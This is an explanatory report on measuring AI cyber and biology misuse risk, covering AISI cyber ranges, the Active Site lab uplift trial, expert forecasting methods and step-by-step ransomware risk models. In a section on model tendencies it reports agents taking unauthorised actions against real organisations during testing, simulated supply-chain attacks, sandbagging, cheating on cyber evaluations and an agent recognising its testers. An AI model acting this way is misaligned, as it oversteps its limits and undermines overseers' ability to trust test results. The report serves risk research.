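A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole sequence of attack steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts build its ranges and starts the model with initial access to the network. The result can help estimate the chance that an attacker who has gained access goes on to take control. Multiplying scores on separate tasks would not estimate this chance reliably, because an agent that fails on one route can look for another.

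*AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, May 2026) reported results from two of AISI's ranges. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

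AISI published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not deliberately build in a route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. The calculation that analysts apply to years without an event also works for runs without a failure. Twelve successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range above 78%, with 95% confidence. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one.

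GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the range took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That cost can help analysts estimate how many attacks people will attempt. Even if only 1% of attacks at that price succeeded against real companies, each success would cost about $17,000, and a single ransom payment could be many times that amount.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the range had automated protection but no people watching for intruders. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services without having to break into them first. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do. A real attack could still be less likely to succeed than the result suggests, because the attacker would also have to get in and avoid the security staff. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre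 cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Other researchers can run similar tests with *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges. The models tested on it exploited real web flaws, moved through company-like networks and altered their code to get past individual machines' defences.

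### The Active Site trial

The largest uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The research non-profit Active Site ran it to find out whether AI models could help beginners with the kinds of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results.

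The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course in using such models. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no methods, so they had to work out the procedures and materials themselves. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

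Participants had five tasks, starting with a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The last task was measuring a quantity of RNA. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. The table combines the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* with the ratios and 95% confidence intervals from Hong and colleagues. A ratio above 1 favours the group with AI.

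| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

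Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks, and none of the differences in the table is statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. At the internet group's success rate, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues found in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that outside forecasters had also expected more uplift than the trial showed.

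The group with AI did better on finer measures. It had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks, and it succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raises success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

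The same statistical model directly estimates that AI multiplies the chance of completing all three core tasks by 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the 1.42 to each task in turn would give 2.9. Uplift at single steps does not simply multiply, because the effect differed between tasks and people who are good at one task tend to be good at the next.

Hong and colleagues caution against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, and the DNA assembly task was simpler than it would be in practice. The results therefore do not show that a beginner could complete such a project independently. The estimates for single tasks are harder to interpret than the main result, because participants chose which tasks to attempt and had to pass some before starting others. More practised users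 or later models might do better. The trial covered only beginners, and experts may gain more or less.

### Why strong biology scores gave beginners little help

Before the trial, benchmark results had suggested that the models could help a great deal. A co-author of the trial, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models participants could use, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to Hindustan Times, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, also found that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that models were helping non-experts succeed at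 laboratory work previously out of their reach.

These findings are compatible with the trial. A model can write a sound protocol that a beginner cannot carry out. Hong and colleagues also place AISI's hands-on work among earlier studies that were small, short or both. Experts write the benchmark questions, so each question already contains the details that matter. A beginner may not know which details to mention or notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial's wide intervals also do not rule out a useful amount of help.

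The models' mistakes explain part of the result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, SecureBio and RAND, November 2026) re-examines the DNA assembly task. Before assembling anything, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and by what method, which they could do on a screen. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but their notebooks showed that only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. Wrong advice was therefore a larger obstacle, and lack of manual skill a smaller one, than it had first appeared.

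Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and would give better answers to poor prompts. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That would be 32% of the group, compared with 18% of those with the internet alone. The 32% is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, the calculation gives modellers a reason to put today's uplift for beginners above the 2025 estimate.

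### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In a misuse scenario, a model gives a person the ability to cause harm that they intend. For loss of control, a modeller also has to estimate how often an AI system would act against its developer's wishes unprompted. For example, the chance that a system escapes is roughly the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. AISI has a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of the isolated environments they run in, which helps estimate the chance of success. To estimate the chance of an attempt, researchers have to give a system opportunities to misbehave and count how often it does.

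Some evidence about tendencies has come from tests of ability that went wrong. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026 with several models. In 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. The 8% rate is a poor estimate for either model, because it averages over several models and a hacking challenge is more likely to prompt such behaviour than ordinary work is. Simulations are safer and let researchers compare models under the same conditions. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more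 often than earlier OpenAI models had.

A system could also work against its developer by deliberately doing a job badly, and AISI tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Deliberate failure would also make tests of ability less reliable. If a model could complete 40% of the tasks in a test of dangerous skills but failed half of those on purpose, it would score only 20%. Researchers call this sandbagging, and AISI has evaluated ten methods of detecting it. Cheating can raise a score instead, and AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability.

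### How quickly results go out of date

A test stops distinguishing between models once they get nearly everything right, and a perfect score gives the modeller only a lower limit on a model's ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. By May, two models were solving almost all of the longest tasks in the test, Help Net Security reported, and AISI warned that it could not calculate the length reliably if it gave them more computing power. Harder tests only partly solve this problem. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and expected it to withstand every model released in 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra cracked it in five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

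Models may also be able to tell that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI described an agent that it had placed in an isolated environment. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. This is a particular problem for measuring tendencies, because if a system behaves well only when it detects a test, good test results are no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, however many there are.

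Trials are the slowest method, so their results are often out of date when published. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, within the range for major biology benchmarks, but took four people more than a year. The co-author writing for METR proposes running trials about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. This works only if a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model. The National Cyber Security Centre expects downloadable models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. Testing a company's model with its safeguards off can therefore give an early estimate of the abilities attackers will have, without any safeguards, some months later.

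Researchers can also compare a new model with an older one instead of with no AI. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster. Those assigned to Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A modeller could use such a ratio to update an earlier estimate of uplift, but would still need a no-AI baseline from another source.

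### From a completed task to a completed attack

The experiments leave out much of what an attacker must do. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, and its participants did not have to work in secret. The models in Zero Energy started inside the network and faced no security team. If the missing steps are independent of the measured one, doubling the chance of success at the measured step doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, however small that chance is. The assumption fails if AI also helps with the missing steps, or if people who complete the measured step only because of AI are less capable than those who would have completed it without AI. A measured ratio is therefore more useful to a modeller than the success rates used to calculate it, but it still needs adjusting.

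There is little public evidence on how much AI adds to the risk from chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The British government's summary reports that models outperform researchers with PhDs on tests of chemistry knowledge as well as biology. Active Site says researchers could extend its method to chemical synthesis, but its own trial covered only biology. The British summary lists no results for radiological or nuclear tasks. Public tests in these areas would be hard to design because detailed questions and answers could help an attacker. The gap may matter less for nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is obtaining material. It matters more for chemical weapons because Aum Shinrikyo struggled with production and delivery, and a test of chemistry knowledge does not measure how much AI would help with either.

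## What panels of experts and forecasters estimate

Many risk factors have not been measured through records or experiments. For example, nobody is known to have caused an epidemic with the help of AI, and no trial can measure how often someone would. Researchers estimate such factors through expert elicitation, a structured procedure in which a panel gives probabilities or quantities and indicates how uncertain they are. Some panels consist of specialists, and others include superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

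### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

In an open meeting, senior or confident people can sway everyone else's estimates. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, tries to prevent this by keeping answers anonymous. Each panellist writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and arguments, and panellists may then revise their estimates. After two or more rounds, the organisers combine the final answers.

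Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, chose Delphi partly because it removes accidental disagreement. A panellist who misread a definition can correct their answer in the next round, so the remaining differences are more likely to be real. But panellists may also move their answers towards the middle because seeing other people's answers makes them doubt their own. A narrower range in the last round is therefore weak evidence that the panel has become more accurate.

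The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation. Panellists first research the question and answer it privately. They then see each other's answers without names and discuss them, mainly to share evidence and settle what the question means. Nobody has to agree. Each panellist makes a second private estimate, and the organisers aggregate these, usually by averaging them. For a quantity, the question has four parts:

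1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The best guess comes third because people who state it first tend to set their limits too close to it. The fourth answer, the expert's confidence in the range, lets the organisers compare ranges from different experts. Suppose an expert thinks that between 20 and 80 groups will attempt some kind of attack next year, with a best guess of 40 and 60% confidence in the range. To turn this into a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, which gives 10 to 100. This is only a rule of thumb, but without it the organisers would treat one expert's 60% range as if it were as certain as another's 90% range.

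Delphi and IDEA usually weight every panellist equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that weights panellists by their performance on test questions whose answers the organisers already know. For each question, panellists give a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, about one true answer in 20 should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

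An expert's calibration score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, while an overconfident expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.00014. The organisers multiply each score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, since very wide ranges are easy to get right. They can also drop anyone below a cut-off. In this example, the first expert would get almost all the weight.

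Cooke's method works best when the test questions resemble the ones the experts are needed to answer. A modeller could test cyber experts on last year's ransomware losses, but someone who knows those figures may have no special insight into an attack on a national power grid. For loss of control, hardly any relevant questions have known answers that could be used in a test.

Modellers also use panels to estimate single steps of an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses one panel of people and another of language models prompted to answer as experts. In the best-known studies, panels answer questions about whole outcomes instead.

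### How the pooling rule changes the answer

Suppose five experts estimate the yearly chance of some catastrophe at 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.5%, 1% and 20%. Three common ways of combining them give very different results:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | Fifth root of the product | 0.1% |
| Median | Middle answer | 0.5% |
| Arithmetic mean | Sum divided by five | 4.3% |

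The arithmetic mean is the right choice if exactly one of the five experts is correct and there is no way to tell which. It also suits a calculation of expected harm, because most of that harm comes from the possibility that the most worried expert is right. But the mean then depends almost entirely on that expert's answer of 20%, without which it would be 0.38%.

The geometric mean treats a tenfold difference the same at any point on the scale, which makes it sensitive to very low answers. If the most optimistic expert had said one in a billion instead of one in a million, the mean would have fallen from 0.1% to 0.025%, although no evidence could distinguish the two answers. A single answer of zero would make the result zero. Forecasters often average the odds this way instead of the probabilities, so that the pooled chances of the event happening and not happening add up to 100%. For small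 probabilities, the result is nearly the same.

A few extremely high or low answers barely change the median. This limits the effect of careless answers, but also of answers from a well-informed minority. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs many of the panels on AI risk, usually reports medians, while Saeri and colleagues report arithmetic means, so part of the gap between their headline figures may come from how they combine individual answers.

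### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. The institute then asked how the forecast would change in 13 scenarios, each with AI at a stated level of ability.

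The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI had matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting questions described earlier. Assuming that AI had some other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

The 0.3% that the institute calls a baseline is the panel's unconditional forecast for 2028, so it already includes whatever help from AI the panellists expected. The fivefold rise therefore doesn't measure how much AI adds to the risk compared with having no AI. The rise also reflects more than the test result itself, because a panellist told that AI has passed a hard test will assume that it has improved in other ways too.

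The panel also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular living virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if governments required leading models to stay proprietary, developers protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and major economies made sellers of synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders. Those measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The 0.4% assumes a policy that is not in place, since anyone can still download capable models.

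Most of the panellists expected these abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but AI already had one of them. The institute and SecureBio ran the virology test and found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team in April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives o3's score as 43.8%. The institute thought AI had probably also passed a second threshold, on long written questions about biological threats.

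Taken literally, the panel's answers imply that its forecast should have risen from 0.3% to about 1.5% once o3's result was known. But in a later survey by the same institute, Parry and colleagues put a nearly identical question to 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists some months after o3 had passed the test, and the median was still 0.3%. The panels differed, and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the estimate, if anything. The first panel may have assumed that an AI able to pass the test would be much more useful in a laboratory than o3 proved to be. Modellers should be careful about replacing 0.3% with 1.5% just because the stated condition has been met.

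In the later survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, so even the middle half of the panel disagreed by a factor of 200. If the top quarter averaged 5%, the arithmetic mean would be above 1.3%, more than four times the median. The range narrowed considerably after respondents saw the results of the Active Site laboratory trial and each other's forecasts. The 95% confidence intervals in the 2025 study's chart show how much each median might change with a different sample of experts. They don't measure the spread of answers, because they shrink as a panel grows even if its members disagree as much as before.

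A model of attacks cannot use either figure directly. In the later survey, "human-caused" included accidental laboratory leaks as well as deliberate releases, so a modeller would first have to estimate how much of the 0.3% comes from accidents.

### The Delphi study of 24 AI risks

The study by Saeri and colleagues, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, is much broader, covering 24 categories of risk from an existing catalogue. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the written reasons for them.

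Experts rated the severity only of risks on which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world in which governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The table shows the average probability they gave to catastrophe for the categories closest to misuse and loss of control, with 95% confidence intervals where the main results list them.

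| Category | Experts claiming expertise | Business as usual | With practical mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |

These numbers are much higher than the forecast of 0.3% a year, partly because they cover a longer period. If the chance is the same every year, 21% over five years is about 4.6% a year, or about three times the biorisk panel's 1.5%.

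Most of the rest probably comes from how a catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as a catastrophe if it reached the threshold for any one of ten kinds of harm. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would $100 billion in financial losses, several countries losing power, or a global loss of privacy. Adding ways to qualify can only raise the probability. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 18%. The true increase would be smaller because real harms are not independent. A collapse of infrastructure, for example, would also cause large financial losses.

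The financial threshold is much easier to meet than the one for deaths. During a pilot, the researchers raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage every year. But the question covered five years, so losses of $20 billion a year would meet the new threshold. A panellist who added up the losses could reasonably have counted a continued rise in ordinary cybercrime as a catastrophe, while another may have imagined a single disaster that killed a million people. The average therefore may combine estimates for very different events.

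Broad categories have a similar effect. The category for cyberattacks and weapons ranges from criminals writing better malicious software to states building autonomous weapons, and includes all four kinds of CBRN weapon, so a modeller can't extract separate figures for biological attacks or cyberattacks. It also overlaps with the category of dangerous capabilities, which includes skill at weapons design and hacking, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI model that helped someone design a biological weapon would fit both categories, so adding the two percentages would count some catastrophes twice.

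The layout of the question may have raised the figures further. People tend to spread probability across whatever options a form gives them, and an even spread over five severity levels puts 20% on catastrophe. The panel's average severity for the top categories was 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, above the 3 that an even spread would give, so an even spread doesn't fully explain its answers. Still, the panel gave all 24 categories, including toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people, more than a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 even with mitigations. The percentages are therefore hard to read as frequencies.

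Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn against combining them. Under business as usual, 18 categories each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more, but they are likely to be correlated, and the panel did not estimate the joint probability.

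The ranking is more useful than the absolute values, because the same scale and much the same biases apply to every category. But the top five average severities lie between 3.44 and 3.49, too close to support a firm order. Comparing the scenarios shows that the experts expected mitigations to nearly halve the chance of catastrophe in the categories closest to misuse and loss of control. The survey deliberately left the mitigations vague, so panellists may have imagined quite different policies, and the results can't be tied to particular ones.

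### Loss of control and the 2022 tournament

The long-range forecasts closest to loss of control are about AI causing human extinction or an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. These forecasts leave out less severe losses of control, and some of the extinctions they cover could involve people deliberately misusing AI.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts worked through 172 questions on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They forecast in several stages, with incentives for both accuracy and persuasive arguments. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* gives the median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts.

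Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the predictions. Both groups had expected much slower AI progress than occurred. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
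| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' 3% may not be the better estimate of extinction, because superforecasters were more accurate on the climate questions. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. In both fields, experts had expected faster technological progress than superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate.

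Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate. Participants' accuracy was almost unrelated to how high they estimated long-term risks to be. Individuals did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat a rule that extended the current trend.

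The AI results weaken one argument for a low estimate, that dangerous systems are a long way off. They have less bearing on whether such a system would act against people or whether people could stop it, so someone who was badly wrong about mathematics benchmarks could still be right about both.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together people worried about AI and sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The gap is so wide partly because the institute chose people for their opposing views.

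Neither side moved much towards the other. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. By their own estimates, then, a few more years of evidence would not settle most of their disagreement.

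A newer project follows the same people over time. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. By spring 2026, the panellists expected AI to have a greater impact in 2040 than they had forecast nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

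### Who answers, and what they are asked

People who think a risk is serious are more likely to study it and to fill in a survey about it. Saeri and colleagues can trace 826 experts from invitation to response, of whom 163 completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form. About 79% of those who gave a region were from North America or Europe. Asking people only about their own specialities may also have raised the estimates, since specialists may worry most about what they know best. The tournament had the same problem, because its organisers recruited some biology experts for their existing work on existential risks. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* cautions against treating those experts as representative of the field.

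Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title by forecasting accurately on questions, often about geopolitics, that were settled quickly. Jackson and colleagues regard specialists as the most valid source of estimates, but a scarce one. They leave open whether superforecasters can judge how much a given AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. When a study reports the two groups separately, a modeller can at least see how much the choice between them matters. The groups' estimates differed little in the biorisk study but eightfold for extinction from AI.

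Small differences in wording can matter as much. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but those tournaments set the threshold at around 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues set theirs at one million deaths, or any of the other harms. According to a discussion attached to *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of one question in its longitudinal panel. The question had asked panellists to predict how others would judge an outcome, not how likely the outcome was.

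Asking related questions together can reveal inconsistent answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people from any source, and separately the chance of one directly caused by AI. A panellist whose second estimate was higher than the first would be inconsistent. The panellists also forecast financial losses from cybercrime, which can be checked against regular data, unlike the catastrophe forecasts.

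Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.1% and 0.001%, even though it changes expected harm a hundredfold. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages changed the answers so much that it surprised the organisers. The effect was probably weaker among the tournament's own participants, who had thought about the risks beforehand or were used to working with probabilities. If a form asks for whole percentage points, someone who believes the chance is 0.1% has to enter either 0% or 1%, which is ten times too high.

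Practice would help forecasters if it came with feedback on their accuracy. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* cites weather forecasters as a well-calibrated group and notes that overconfidence depends on how often people learn whether they were right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) observe in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on existential risk forecasts is slow and that good short-term stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

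## Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, step by step

A step-by-step model of a cyberattack indicates which parts AI would make easier, which a forecast of the whole catastrophe does not, but it needs many more estimates. The research organisation SaferAI published nine such models in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the general method, and Murray and colleagues apply it to cyberattacks.

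The method has six steps. Modellers choose the scenarios, break each one into risk factors, and estimate those factors for attackers without AI. They then pick key risk indicators (here, benchmark scores), ask experts what the factors would be if attackers had AI with a given score, and combine the answers by simulation. The experts also consider scores that no AI has reached yet, so when a better AI model comes out, modellers can look up the estimate for its score without asking them again.

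### Choosing the scenarios

Murray and colleagues define each scenario by its actor, target and method. They grade actors on a five-level scale from RAND. The lowest level is an amateur with a few days and $1,000, and the highest is a state operation with 1,000 specialists, several years and $1 billion. They reviewed the possible combinations with four cybersecurity experts, favouring attacks that had been common. They dropped near-duplicates, unrealistic combinations such as amateurs sabotaging power grids, and attacks for which they expected AI to make no real difference. Because of that last exclusion, the share of scenarios in which AI raises the risk is not an estimate of how many kinds of cyberattack AI helps with.

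| Attacker's level | Target | Method | Estimated risk with late-2025 AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small firms and regional banks | Phishing and altered invoices | Higher (largest rise) |
| 2 | Small organisations with valuable data | Data theft using bought passwords, then extortion | Higher |
| 2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing to steal passwords for resale | Higher |
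| 3 | Banks, retailers and telecoms firms | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| 3 | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| 3 | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
| 4 | Regional power utility | Sabotage | Higher |
| 4 | Major power utility | Sabotage | Higher |
| 5 | Large aerospace and weapons contractor | Espionage with malicious software that rewrites itself | Lower |

The two ransomware scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, as do the two power-grid scenarios. The team paired them to see whether AI would let attackers move on to larger and better-defended victims.

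### Four factors and a chain of steps

Every model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. Separating the number of attackers from the attempts each one makes shows whether AI brings in new attackers or lets existing ones attack more often.

The team models an attack's chance of success as a chain of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how real attackers behave. The catalogue lists 14 tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or copying data out of it, and many techniques for achieving each one. The team includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. It decided against mapping every route through one typical network because a single network would have represented others poorly and the experts would have had too many questions to answer.

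If an attack has n steps, and sᵢ means that step i succeeds, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Each term is the chance that the attacker completes a step after completing the one before. Some steps can involve several techniques, which the team combines by one of three rules. Suppose technique A works 30% of the time and technique B 20%, independently of each other.

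- AND applies if the attacker needs both: P(A) × P(B), or 6%.
- OR applies if either is enough and the attacker can try both: P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B), or 44%.
- CHOICE applies if either is enough but the attacker can try only one. The chance is then between 20% and 30%, depending on how often attackers pick each technique.

A modeller who used OR where CHOICE was correct would overstate the chance by about half or more.

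### A baseline for ransomware against small firms

The most fully documented of the nine baselines covers ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues estimate that without AI, 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, succeed in 6.4% of them and cause about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack, for a total of $102 million a year. The steps with the lowest estimated success rates are running malicious code on the victim's machines (50%), getting in (60%) and spreading to other machines (65%). The overall success rate is much lower than the rate for any single step because an attack must succeed at every step.

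These figures also limit how much AI can raise an attack's overall chance of success. An AI model that made it certain that attackers would get in would raise that chance by only two-thirds, and one that made every step certain would raise it no more than 16-fold. The figures don't limit the number of attackers or how many attempts they make.

About four-fifths of the damage is the victim's recovery cost, estimated at $650,000. The rest is ransom, which the team puts at $165,000 per successful attack by assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. As a check, the team calculated what the attackers would earn. Each group would take in about $2.1 million a year, and similar earnings across some 3,000 people in the ransomware business would total about $600 million. The analysis firm Chainalysis put actual ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The agreement is reassuring, but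 the check tests only the product of factors such as the number of attempts and the success rate. Half as many attempts with twice the success rate would give the same total. The check also doesn't cover recovery costs.

### Benchmarks as key risk indicators

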